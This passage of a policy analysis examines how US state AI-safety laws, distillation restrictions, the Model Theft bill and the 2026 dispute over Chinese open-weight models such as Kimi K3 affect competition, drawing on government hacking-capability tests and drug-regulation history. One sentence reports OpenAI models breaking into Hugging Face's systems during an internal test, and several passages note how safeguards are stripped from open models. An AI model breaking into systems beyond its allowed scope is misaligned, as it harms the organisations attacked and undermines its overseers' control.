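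The timing of compliance may be more difficult than the cost. SB 53's threshold is based on revenue in the previous calendar year, and the law has no grace period, so a company that passes $500 million in February has more than ten months to prepare, while one that passes it in mid-December has two weeks. Most companies would know in advance that they were approaching the threshold, but a start-up with a sudden success might not have hired anyone to write the required framework.

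California, New York and Illinois at least set their thresholds at the same level. DWT's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three laws as similar enough to amount to a national standard in practice. A growing company can write one framework and use it, with small changes, in all three states. It still has to learn three reporting systems, and California allows 15 days to report an incident that New York requires it to report within 72 hours.

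The Illinois audit is likely to be the most expensive step, and a shortage of auditors could raise its cost further. When California was considering audits, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection proposed waiting until 2030 to give a "nascent industry" time to grow. Illinois will require them two years earlier, so newcomers could face the same shortage as under Anthropic's proposal. But the audit is yearly and doesn't delay any particular release. If the auditor were late, the company would be breaking the law, but it wouldn't automatically have to take its model off the market.

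In the EU, a company's obligations jump with its first large training run, perhaps before it has any customers. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher, so companies with turnover below €500 million can lose a larger share of it. A start-up with €20 million in turnover could in theory lose three-quarters of it, while Google could lose no more than 3%. The Commission is unlikely to impose the maximum on a small company that makes an honest mistake, but an investor would still have to consider the risk.

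The EU also gave incumbents more time for their old models. Developers have until August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply, according to SCAI's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, while newer models had to comply from the start. Such an exemption could entrench incumbents, but this one helps them very little because models age so quickly that few customers in 2027 will choose one from early 2025 over a new one.

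New York may soon require more of the companies above its threshold. A proposed second version of the RAISE Act would require audits by state-licensed firms and could limit the compute that AI companies use, according to StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026). The audits would be another cost for a company just past the threshold. A limit on compute, like Amodei's proposed speed limit, might instead hold back the leaders more than their followers.

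## Restrictions on distillation: provider terms, the White House memorandum and the Model Theft bill

The state testing laws do not apply to most small developers. Restrictions on distillation have no such size threshold, and small developers rely on distillation more than large ones do. Companies that sell access to leading models forbid customers from training competing models on the outputs, and since April 2026 the White House has treated mass distillation by Chinese companies as a threat to national security. A bill to punish foreign distillers has passed a House committee but has not become law.

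### How one model learns from another

Distillation trains a "student" model on the outputs of a "teacher" model. In the original method, the student learned from the teacher's probabilities as well as its answers, as Sokhansanj explains in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* (2026), a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI. For example, a teacher might give a photograph a 70% chance of showing a wolf, 25% a husky and 5% a fox. The student can learn from these percentages that huskies look a lot like wolves, which it couldn't learn from the answer "wolf" alone.

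Companies that sell access to language models mostly return only text, so distillers now train on text. A developer that wants its model to fix software bugs might write 100,000 programming tasks, send them to a stronger model, the teacher, and save the answers, including any reasoning the provider shows. It then runs each proposed fix, discards the ones that fail and trains its own model, the student, on the rest. Training adjusts the student's parameters so that each word of a good answer becomes more probable given the words before it. The developer can also have the teacher grade the student's attempts and use the grades as rewards in further training.

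Much of the saving comes from not having to search for good answers. Suppose the student solves a hard task once in 200 attempts and the teacher solves it half the time. A developer using only the student needs about 200 attempts to get one correct solution, but only about two requests if it uses the teacher.

DeepSeek measured the benefit of distillation in its 2025 report on its R1 model. It first trained a model with 32 billion parameters by trial and error, without a teacher model, and that version solved 47% of the problems from a hard mathematics competition. When DeepSeek instead trained the same starting model on about 800,000 examples prepared with R1's help, it solved 72.6%. DeepSeek owned R1, so it didn't need another company's permission.

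Distillation doesn't replace the long first stage of training, in which a model learns language and general knowledge from a vast amount of text. A distiller has to pay for that stage or start from somebody else's open-weight model.

Most distillation is routine. Frontier developers distil their own models into smaller, cheaper versions for customers, as Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) acknowledges. Nathan Lambert, who has helped build the open Olmo models at the research institute Ai2, gives other examples in Interconnects' *The distillation panic*. Ai2 trained Olmo on outputs from a mixture of open and closed models, and Nvidia trained its latest Nemotron models largely on outputs from Chinese open-weight models.

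It is often unclear what counts as distillation. A developer might use GPT to produce a first batch of examples, train a small model on them to turn PDFs into clean text, use that model to convert millions of documents, and then train a new model from scratch on the converted text. Lambert asks whether the new model is distilled from GPT, and there is no obvious answer.

### Broken contracts and false accounts

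The word "distillation" now covers very different conduct. An owner might distil its own model or let others do so. A customer might pay for an account in its own name and train a competing model on the outputs, in breach of the provider's terms. Or a company might collect outputs on a large scale through fraudulent accounts.

The terms for Claude and GPT generally forbid customers from using the models to create competing language models, and Google has a similar clause for Gemini. Providers have rarely enforced these clauses. Before the recent action against Chinese developers, Lambert knew of only one prominent case in which a provider had restricted a company's accounts.

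In court, a lawyer for OpenAI asked Elon Musk whether his AI company, xAI, had ever distilled OpenAI's technology. Musk answered that AI companies generally distil one another. Asked whether that was a yes, he said "Partly." xAI, now SpaceXAI, is one of the biggest users of AI compute, so distillation is not limited to companies that are short of compute.

Sokhansanj argues that "theft" is a poor legal description of distillation, although developers and politicians often use the word. A distiller never gets the model's weights or code. Copyright protects AI outputs only when a person has contributed enough to them, and distillation does not by itself copy a patented method. Trade secret law requires the owner to keep the information secret, which is hard to claim for answers that any customer can buy.

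Sokhansanj allows that the trade secret case would be different if distillers could get a model's full private reasoning, but saw no evidence in July 2026 that they could. That finding now looks less certain. In October, Anthropic reported a 10- to 100-fold fall in the number of reasoning tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) that distillers extracted, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), so distillers must have been getting some of the reasoning before.

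The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking, is more promising. Since the Supreme Court's 2021 decision in *Van Buren v. United States*, breaking a service's terms has generally not been enough to violate the act, but using a false identity to regain access after a provider has cut it off might be. The newer proposals partly blur this distinction between breaking a contract and faking an identity.

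### The memorandum and the advisory

On 23 April 2026, Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, sent federal agencies a memorandum, NSTM-4, on what he called adversarial distillation, according to Digital Policy Alert's *White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued memorandum*. In it, he blames foreign companies, mainly in China, for "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns". According to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, the administration committed to share information with American AI companies, help them co-ordinate their defences, develop best practices with them, and "explore a range of measures" to hold foreign distillers accountable.

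None of this is a ban, and the memorandum set no penalties. Kratsios called legitimate distillation a "vital part" of creating open models. He wrote that foreign distillers could not reproduce the full capabilities of American models, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026).

In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI went further and named six companies: DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), the agencies accused them of extracting billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. The agencies disputed DeepSeek's well-known figure of $5.6 million for training a model because it leaves out the cost of the distilled data. They also said Moonshot had used a significant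 amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3.

The advisory lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models DeepSeek distilled by mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI and Anthropic did not release those two models until later that year. The agencies may have meant later versions of R1 and V3, but then their dates are wrong. They thought the Chinese government was probably aware of the campaigns, which is a weaker claim than saying it directed them. A Chinese embassy spokesman called the allegations a deliberate attack on China's AI development, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*.

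The named companies faced no immediate penalty. Zhou's *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (2026) reports that, as of mid-October, the government had not put any Chinese open-weight developer on the Entity List over distillation. Foreign organisations on the list generally cannot receive controlled American goods or technology without a licence.

The agencies also advised providers to subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers. The Next Web objects that a wrongly suspected customer would get worse answers and have no way of knowing. The customers most at risk are probably start-ups that send many similar requests, for instance to test their own product, because that can look a lot like collecting training data.

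### The Model Theft bill

Representatives Bill Huizenga and John Moolenaar introduced the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, H.R. 8283, on 15 April 2026, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it unanimously a week later. The Chinese news site 虎嗅网 reported in July that the House had passed the bill (*美国加速立法应对'对抗性蒸馏'*, 2026), but it almost certainly mistook the committee vote for a House vote. *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill Before It Becomes Law* (Maldonado, 2026) mentions only the committee, and in mid-November *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) was still calling for the bill to become law. In December, The Business Times did not list it among the AI measures in the House's final defence bill.

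As introduced, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026) defines a "model extraction attack" as the unauthorised extraction of a closed model's capabilities to develop or improve another AI model. The queries must also get round access controls, use fraudulent or unauthorised credentials, or break terms that forbid training other models on the outputs. Because any one of these is enough, a company that used its real name and paid every bill could still commit an "attack" by breaking those terms.

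This gives providers unusual influence over the scope of the offence. If OpenAI's terms banned customers from using GPT's answers to improve any AI model, even a spam filter, the definition would cover more conduct without a vote in Congress. Maldonado, who supports the bill, points out that terms of service vary between providers, change often, and forbid a lot of conduct that poses little security risk. She would limit the offence to intentional account fraud combined with systematic extraction, and exempt open-source development, academic research and security testing.

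The penalties would apply only to foreigners. The bill covers companies from China, Russia and other countries of concern, as well as "any foreign person or entity" that carries out an extraction attack. The table applies the two definitions to some examples.

| Conduct | Breaks provider's terms? | Breaks computer-fraud law? | Punishable under H.R. 8283 as introduced? | Punishable under Maldonado's definition? |
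|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic distils its own model | No | No | No | No |
| American start-up with an honest account trains a rival to Claude | Yes | Probably not | No | No |
| French start-up does the same | Yes | Probably not | Yes | No |
| Chinese developer uses thousands of fraudulent accounts | Yes | Possibly | Yes | Yes |

The bill would therefore have done nothing about xAI's distillation of OpenAI's models, while a French company that did the same could face sanctions. The bill poses little direct risk to American challengers and might help them by making trouble for their foreign rivals.

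Under the bill, the State Department would have 180 days to identify foreign attackers and the companies that supplied their fraudulent accounts. It would publish the attackers' names for up to five years. A committee of officials would vote on whether to add certain attackers, along with companies that they own or that own them, to the Entity List. The president could also freeze their American assets, but would not have to. According to Just Security, this discretion gives the US government something to bargain with.

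Much of the evidence would probably come from American developers, which have a commercial interest in the result. The government would consult them and could not publish their confidential information without permission, so a foreign company might be listed without seeing the case against it. Maldonado recommends that the government publish a summary of its evidence for each listing, even if it has to keep some sources secret.

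A milder, bipartisan bill from October 2026 would have federal officials write guidance on distillation attacks and bring companies together on cyber defence, according to *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (Johnson, 2026).

### What the copying costs

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. If the average answer was 2,000 tokens long, they collected about 32 billion tokens. These would have cost about $480,000 at $15 per million tokens, the price of Anthropic's mid-range Sonnet models at the time. The table shows each company's share of that cost.

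| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Cost at $15 per million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | 13 million | $390,000 |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | $102,000 |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | $4,500 |

A distiller would often want the most capable model, which costs more. The total is $800,000 at $25 per million tokens and $1.6 million at $50. These totals exclude the cost of the accounts and the charge for the questions, which is usually much lower per token. Even the higher total is less than 1% of the roughly $200 million in chip rental for a training run of 10^26 FLOP.

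Training on the answers is cheaper still. It takes roughly six operations per token for each parameter in use, so a student with 100 billion parameters would need about 1.9 × 10^22 FLOP to train on all 32 billion tokens once. That costs about $38,000 at the B300 price used earlier. Anthropic argues that export controls help limit distillation because extraction on this scale requires advanced chips. But such a low training cost suggests that the controls do little to stop a company training on answers it has already collected. They matter more for the first stage of training, and for the reinforcement learning that some distillers do with tasks Claude has written.

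Later campaigns were probably much larger. According to 许's *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, Anthropic said in October that it had turned away paying distillers whose traffic came to trillions of tokens. Two trillion output tokens would cost $30 million at the same price. Anthropic therefore loses revenue by blocking distillers, which makes its complaint more credible. It also hopes to protect much larger revenue from customers who might otherwise choose a Chinese copy.

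### How much the copies owe to the originals

MiniMax's distillation campaign provides some of the clearest evidence that distillers value Claude's answers. Anthropic caught the campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. But this doesn't show how good MiniMax's own model would have been without Claude's answers.

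Anthropic has also published an experiment in which it trained one student model on the full reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 and another on summaries of that reasoning. The first solved 80.4% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, and the second solved 71.8%. Full reasoning therefore left about 30% fewer problems unsolved, which is a good reason for Anthropic to hide it. But the two results don't show how much distillation helped overall, because they don't include the score of a student that learned nothing from Claude. The summaries added very little if that student would have scored 70%, but a great deal if it would have scored 40%.

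DeepSeek's case complicates the claim that distillation explains most of China's progress. Sokhansanj notes that it had far fewer exchanges with Claude than MiniMax or Moonshot, yet makes some of China's most powerful models. Perhaps it did no more than American companies routinely do. But it may also have distilled other companies' models. According to Just Security, Microsoft's researchers saw people they linked to DeepSeek take large volumes of data from OpenAI's service in 2024.

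The September advisory does not settle how much the six companies depend on distillation. The agencies called it the "core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' AI development, citing the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. But distillation costs so little that a company could use it heavily even if it helped only slightly. The delay to Z.AI's GLM-5.5, which came partly from better defences in America, is probably better evidence of dependence, although the report of it comes from an anonymous source.

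Distillation probably saves trailing developers a good deal of time in areas such as programming, where they can check answers automatically, but the evidence that it accounts for most of their progress is weak. Sokhansanj suggests that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation study how much distillation adds to dangerous abilities, and whether existing open-weight models could give the same help. A good study would train otherwise identical student models with and without a frontier teacher, and would cost much less than many of the policies it could inform.

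### The safety case

Anthropic's main safety argument is that a copy can acquire a model's abilities without its safeguards. This is plausible because many of the safeguards are not in the model's answers. A provider trains its model to refuse certain requests, runs separate filters and watches for suspicious accounts. A distiller who collects working code gets none of these safeguards, and is likely to discard any refusals as useless training data. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) accuses Zhipu, now called Z.AI, of distilling the hacking abilities of leading American models. Epoch AI found Z.AI's best model only months behind the frontier in those abilities.

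Whether a model has safeguards depends mostly on who releases it, though. A developer that distils Claude can add its own refusals and filters, and even without distillation, a developer can leave them out. Distillation does make a model dangerous sooner if it passes on dangerous skills.

Distillation also shortens the American lead in AI. As with export controls, that matters for safety only if American developers would use a longer lead to be careful.

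Kevin Xu, an investor quoted by Interconnects, thinks distillation may help the leading companies. A company that always copies them may never learn how to overtake them, and losing access to their models could force it to learn. Jensen Huang makes a similar argument about chips, and the two are equally hard to test.

### What small developers would lose

A university laboratory that wants 50,000 worked examples of 2,000 tokens each can buy them from a closed model for $1,500 at the price used above. Paying people $20 per example instead would cost $1 million. Google can afford either, and it can also use its own frontier model as a teacher. A complete ban on learning from competitors' outputs would therefore cost the largest developers very little.

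Lambert thinks that most start-ups and research groups with less money than xAI have distilled Claude, GPT or Gemini to some extent. He worries that political anger at Chinese companies will spread to the technique, and that Western academics and small companies will suffer more than the intended targets. He has an interest in the matter, since he builds models by distillation. But his prediction that Chinese companies would carry on regardless is a strong practical objection to a broad ban, because the groups most likely to obey it are under American jurisdiction.

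Garry Tan, who runs the start-up investor Y Combinator, has called for an American distillation regime. Y Combinator owns stakes in many companies that could benefit from cheaper ways to build models. Sokhansanj also argues, on grounds of fairness, that it would be odd to give frontier developers a broad new right to stop others learning from their models, since they trained those models on other people's writing and used published research and open-source software.

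So far, distillation has not visibly discouraged American companies from paying for discoveries, despite the usual argument that nobody will do so if competitors can copy them at once. The agencies date the Chinese campaigns to late 2024 at the latest, and American developers have greatly increased their spending on compute since then. One sponsor of the October bill told Johnson that staying ahead is "incredibly expensive" for American companies. Their incentive to invest might weaken if copying became faster or more complete. That possibility is a better argument for defences than for banning every kind of distillation now.

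### Whether a rule against fraud would be enough

A rule against fraudulent extraction would have covered all 16 million exchanges in Anthropic's February report. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad, so a Chinese developer can hardly distil it without somebody lying about who the customer is. A fraud rule would therefore cover nearly as many of the campaigns that worry the US government most as a ban on learning from outputs would. The additional people restricted by the ban would mostly be honest customers.

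A fraud rule would not stop a start-up, American or French, from openly distilling a model's hacking skills and releasing the result without safeguards. Testing the finished model would address that risk better, because it would find the danger however the model was trained. Just Security describes how Chinese developers also pick up one another's advances from published techniques and open-weight releases, which neither a fraud rule nor a ban would easily prevent.

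The definition of fraud needs some care because a provider could forbid anyone who works for another AI developer to open an account. An engineer at a start-up who signed up with a private email address to try 200 prompts would then be using false credentials. Maldonado's definition would protect the engineer because it also requires systematic extraction. H.R. 8283 as introduced leaves more to interpretation, since officials could infer a customer's purpose from the volume, pattern and timing of the queries.

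Technical defences could limit much of this distillation without a new offence. Anthropic estimates that its latest defences have cut the data that distillers harvest by 90 to 99%. If a distiller had to spend 10 to 100 times as much for the same data, the $480,000 campaign would cost between $4.8 million and $48 million. The estimate is early, and Anthropic can only count the extraction it detects. Anthropic also warns that distillers will move to less protected models unless other providers adopt similar defences.

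These defences place a small burden on newcomers, much less of a barrier than losing the right to learn from the model. According to 许, API accounts opened after 31 August 2026 cannot edit the earlier part of a conversation with some of Anthropic's newest models, and some developers have had to change their software. Anthropic says its filters mistakenly block under 0.1% of legitimate requests, and since late September it has charged for blocked requests. A start-up that sends ten million requests a month could therefore pay for up to 10,000 wrongly blocked requests.

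Even a narrow law would leave providers free to close the accounts of challengers that broke their terms without committing fraud. A provider might ignore a university's breaches for years but cut off a start-up as soon as it won customers. Providers already share some information about distillation through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, but uncertainty about antitrust law has limited how much they share. Just Security recommends that the government clarify the law so that providers can share more. Any exemption should cover evidence of fraud but not the names of customers whose only offence is competing. Otherwise, a start-up that lost access to Claude could lose access to GPT and Gemini in the same week.

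## The July 2026 dispute over open-weight models

A small company can get a strong model without distillation by downloading an open-weight model and adapting it. The best open-weight models are Chinese, and in July 2026 the Trump administration considered restricting them after Moonshot released one that came close to the best American models.

### Kimi K3 and the charge of regulatory capture

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July and promised to publish its weights on 27 July. In blind tests of front-end coding (building the visible part of a website or app), K3 beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026). It also ranked above Anthropic's Opus 4.8 in a broader comparison of text answers, and cost roughly 40% less.

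The next day David Sacks, an AI investor who advises the White House, called the result "concerning". He blamed data-centre bans and proposals for federal approval of new models. Anthropic had proposed such approval five weeks earlier. Sacks warned of controls driven by "companies seeking regulatory capture", meaning rules that companies shape to serve their own interests.

Dean Ball, a former White House official working at OpenAI, predicted that the administration would eventually create regulatory risk around Chinese models. A bank might then avoid Kimi for fear of a future ban, even though no law prohibited its use. Sacks asked whether Ball was advocating regulatory capture, and Ball replied that he was not recommending the idea, according to Axios' *Top Pentagon official blasts OpenAI's Dean Ball* (2026). Ball's prediction is weak evidence of what OpenAI wanted, because he was one employee.

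OpenAI's public statements were milder. According to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models*, a spokesperson said Chinese advances were "not an argument against openness" and called for a national framework for evaluating new models quickly. The company did not explain how open models would fit into that framework. Its president, Greg Brockman, told Fortune (2026) on 23 July that he did not support a ban.

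The Decoder, a technology news site, cites a New York Times report that OpenAI and Anthropic were privately lobbying for restrictions on Chinese open models. Anthropic says it has never advocated a ban. Both could be true, because "restrictions" might include the chip controls and action on distillation that Anthropic openly supports.

### The open letter and Anthropic's reply

On 24 July, 25 companies and organisations published a letter defending open weights. Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* lists the original signatories, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Y Combinator and Hugging Face, which runs a website for sharing models. Google and OpenAI signed over the following weekend, and by 3 August the letter had more than 270 signatories.

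The letter argues that open weights let start-ups use advanced models without training their own or paying frontier prices for every task, and keep customers from depending on one supplier. It accepts that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, but says that closed models can also fail in ways outsiders cannot see. A recent example at the time was OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July that its models had broken into Hugging Face's systems during an internal hacking test.

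Anthropic did not sign. In a reply on 27 July, Amodei called open models without dangerous abilities "a public good" and said that banning American businesses from using Chinese ones would not stop criminals. He wrote that a ban would protect American AI companies from competition, but that this had never been his goal. He repeated Anthropic's calls for tighter chip controls, action against industrial-scale distillation, and compulsory testing, which he said should apply to both open and closed models.

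Techdirt, a technology blog, replied that Amodei opposed a ban on open models while attacking the conditions that make good ones possible. If tests can find dangerous abilities however a model acquired them, it argued, limits on distillation add nothing to safety. This is a good point about criminals using a published model. But Amodei's main fear is that the Chinese government will use a powerful model it never publishes, and no American test would cover such a model. Limits on distillation could address that fear, though they would also protect Anthropic from cheaper competitors.

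### What the government did

The administration had considered restrictions before K3. In 2025 it discussed letting American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for breaches, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reports that an interagency panel approved adding those companies to the Entity List, but that the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing.

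After K3, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions over distillation, and senior officials debated trade bans. They backed off for now after Silicon Valley objected, according to The Decoder's *Silicon Valley's rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*.

In early August the White House finished a testing framework for closed models that developers submit voluntarily. The underlying executive order gives the government up to 30 days for review before launch, according to Fortune (2026). The framework explicitly does not restrict open models after their release. A closed developer that co-operates may therefore wait a month to launch, while Moonshot can release its open models without waiting.

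By mid-November, officials had still taken no punitive action against Chinese AI companies, according to *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026), a Reuters report. They were discussing a rule that would make companies such as Airbnb disclose on their websites that they use Chinese models. The government's November rule on rented chips may slow Moonshot's next model, but it does not affect the weights already on other people's computers.

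Adding Moonshot to the Entity List might not have had much effect on those weights either. Z.AI is already on the list, according to the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), yet it has continued to publish some of the most capable open models.

### What each side sells

The table shows how a ban on Chinese open-weight models in the United States would probably affect some of the companies in the dispute.

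| Company | What it sells or publishes | Likely effect of a ban |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Closed models only | Less pressure on prices |
| OpenAI | Mostly closed models | Less pressure on prices |
| Google | Closed models, cloud computing and some open models | Less competition for its models, but fewer models to host |
| Microsoft | Cloud computing, including access to open models | Fewer models to host |
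| Nvidia | Chips, and its own Nemotron open models | Possibly fewer chip customers, but less competition for Nemotron |
| Meta | Advertising, and the Muse Glimmer open model | Less competition for Muse Glimmer |
| Y Combinator | Owns stakes in start-ups | Higher costs for start-ups that use cheap models |

OpenAI and Google signed a letter defending open-weight models that undercut their own. This is weak evidence against the charge that AI safety measures protect incumbents, because signing committed the companies to nothing and not signing would have drawn the criticism that Anthropic received. On 17 August, three weeks after OpenAI signed, its president, Greg Brockman, published a warning about open-weight models with near-frontier hacking skills.

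The American open-model developer Reflection AI was among the original signatories, although a ban on Chinese open models would have removed its strongest competitors. It may have worried that the ban would eventually extend to its own models. Sacks also has money at stake because he invests in AI. His argument that restrictions would hurt start-ups depends on how many of them use the Chinese models.

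### How much companies depend on Chinese models

Open weights let a start-up run a large model on rented chips without paying to train one. K3's 2.8 trillion parameters take up 1.4 terabytes when stored at four bits each, which fits in the memory of eight Nvidia B300 chips. Renting eight B300s around the clock costs about $500,000 a year at the late-November price, while renting the chips for a training run of 10^26 FLOP costs roughly $200 million. The start-up can also train the model further on its own data, and the developer cannot revoke its access.

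Several well-known companies have used Kimi models. The maker of the coding tool Cursor built its Composer 2 model on a version of Kimi, and DoorDash sends some internal tasks to Kimi. Thinking Machines, an American developer, used Kimi K2.5 to generate early training data for its Inkling model, according to Fortune (2026). Harvey, which sells AI tools for legal work, built its Tenet model on K3, according to an article carried by Webull.

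Chinese models were the three most used in October on OpenRouter, a marketplace where customers can switch easily between models. Their share of usage there is probably higher than their share of the whole market, since customers who want only GPT or Claude can buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic. Airbnb uses Alibaba's Qwen in customer service but says its AI activity "runs overwhelmingly on U.S.-origin models".

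Companies can also adapt and rename a downloaded model without telling anyone. The House Homeland Security Committee and the House select committee on China investigated American use of Chinese models for seven months and found that it was widespread but hard to track. They also found that the United States had no open-weight alternative as good at the same price. A ban in 2026 would therefore have left many start-ups to choose between a weaker model and a more expensive one.

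Even without a ban, Chinese developers can change their licence terms. Moonshot published K3's weights on time but with a restrictive licence, according to *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)*. Some new Chinese licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. Open weights reduce dependence on a supplier, but a company that wants the next version still needs the supplier to publish it.

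### What the safety tests found

A week after K3's release, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and its American counterpart, CAISI, published tests of the model's hacking skills in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). One test gave models 41 known weaknesses in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome and asked them to build attacks. Another put them in a simulated company network, where a complete attack requires 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours.

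| Test | Z.AI's GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Most capable American models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average step reached in the network attack | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
| Complete network attacks, out of 10 | Not given | 1 | 6 and 7 |
| Browser attacks that ran the attacker's own code, out of 41 | Not given | 0 | 20 on average |

K3 was clearly behind the American models, so its release was a weak reason for emergency restrictions on security grounds. But the testers had switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full abilities, and customers normally get those models with safeguards on. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks, so a criminal may find it more useful than a stronger model that refuses to help. K3 completed the full attack in one of ten attempts, but the simulated network had no active defenders, so this does not mean that K3 could break into a well-protected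 company.

The gap between open and closed models has also narrowed. AISI estimated that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, was four to seven months behind the leading closed models in hacking, and that open models from early to mid-2025 were six to ten months behind. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found GLM-5.2 similar in overall ability to an OpenAI model released six months earlier.

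In September, an American frontier developer reported that Z.AI's newest open model could build complete attacks by itself about as well as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. The House report does not name the developer, which presumably competes with Z.AI. But CAISI's parent agency also rated the model the most capable at hacking of any open-weight model so far.

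In one case of real harm, an attacker used a Chinese open-source hacking tool running on a DeepSeek model to break into several of South Korea's largest banks over a few days in late September and early October, according to public reports cited by the committee. It is unclear whether the attacker would have failed without the model, but an American ban would not have taken the model away.

### Testing rules and weights that nobody can recall

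Suppose an open and a closed model are equally good at hacking, and a law allows the release of any model with adequate safeguards. The closed developer can filter requests, check who its customers are, and offer the riskiest abilities only to approved security companies. The open developer can train its model to refuse harmful requests, but the committee says that users can remove the safeguards from Z.AI's model for a few thousand dollars in compute. A careful regulator would have to judge the open model as if it had no safeguards, and might reject it while approving the closed one.

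Mistakes are also harder to correct with an open model. If the commerce secretary suspended a closed model under the FRONTIER Act, customers could not use it while its developer fixed the problem. The same order against an open model could stop its developer from hosting it but would not affect copies already downloaded. For the same reason, an open developer could not fully meet a duty to withdraw a faulty version. Officials would therefore have good reason to ask for more evidence before an open model is published, which would lengthen the wait.

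This puts open developers at a disadvantage, but not necessarily an unfair one, since their mistakes are more dangerous when a model can't be recalled. The open letter's reply is that outside researchers can examine open models and help fix them, as programmers do with open-source software. The comparison only partly works, because a repaired program protects everyone who installs it, but an attacker can keep using the old version of a model. Open models may still help defenders find and repair weaknesses in other software, so the balance of risks and benefits could differ between hacking and biology, where Amodei points out that a defence may take years.

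An American testing law would apply to Reflection AI's weights before publication, but could not stop Moonshot from publishing in Beijing. Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* suggests that models from any country should have to pass tests to enter the American market. This would treat competitors more equally and give Moonshot a commercial reason to co-operate. It would do little about criminals, for the reason Amodei gives against a ban.

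### Delaying the weights and removing hacking material

Chinese developers have tried precautions that leave the weights open. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Z.AI delayed releasing the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks in August while it tested them with selected security partners, then published them under a permissive licence. A challenger can manage a delay this short. It gives defenders a head start, but attackers get the same model afterwards.

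Moonshot made a more lasting change to Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October. It removed material about cyberattacks from the training data, which cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). That doubled the model's failure rate, but it still kept more than four-fifths of the improvement over its predecessor, which had scored 33%.

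Removing data has an advantage over training a model to refuse, because a user cannot restore missing knowledge just by removing the refusals. Someone with hacking material could still train the model on it, and a model that is very good at ordinary programming will probably find some security weaknesses anyway. Moonshot published the weights in November. A strict testing rule might have prevented this, since a model that scores 81% is still much better at hacking than the one that alarmed Washington in July.

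## What earlier rules did to competition in drugs, aircraft and online advertising

No country has required tests of frontier models for long enough to show how such a rule affects competition, so supporters and critics of testing argue from other industries. Supporters point to drugs and aircraft. Amodei prefers the aircraft comparison, and *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for licensing frontier models, describes the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) as "successfully" using approval before sale. Critics point to the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a privacy law that they say helped Google and Facebook.

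### Drugs after 1962

From 1938, American companies had to show the FDA that a new drug was safe, but they could sell it if the agency did not object within a fixed period. In 1962, after the sedative thalidomide had caused severe birth defects in Europe, Congress removed that deadline, required companies to prove that a drug did what they claimed, and gave the FDA control over tests on people. The FDA had already kept thalidomide off the American market under the 1938 law, although some American doctors had received it for experiments.

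Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, found that companies introduced an average of 41.5 drugs with new active ingredients a year from 1951 to 1962, and 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970. To estimate what would have happened without the 1962 law, he used data from 1948 to 1962 to fit an equation relating the number of new drugs to the number of prescriptions, spending on doctors and the stock of drugs already developed. The equation predicted about 41 new drugs a year after 1962, so he attributed the whole fall to the law.

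Peltzman used the American Medical Association's evaluations to check whether the 25 drugs lost each year would have been useless. He counted every drug that might be ineffective or no better than a cheaper one, and found 16 among 80 drugs from 1960–62 and 9 among 94 from 1964–70. The share had fallen by about half, but he estimated that patients saved much less by avoiding bad drugs than they lost by missing good ones. He put the net cost at the equivalent of a 5–10% tax on drug purchases.

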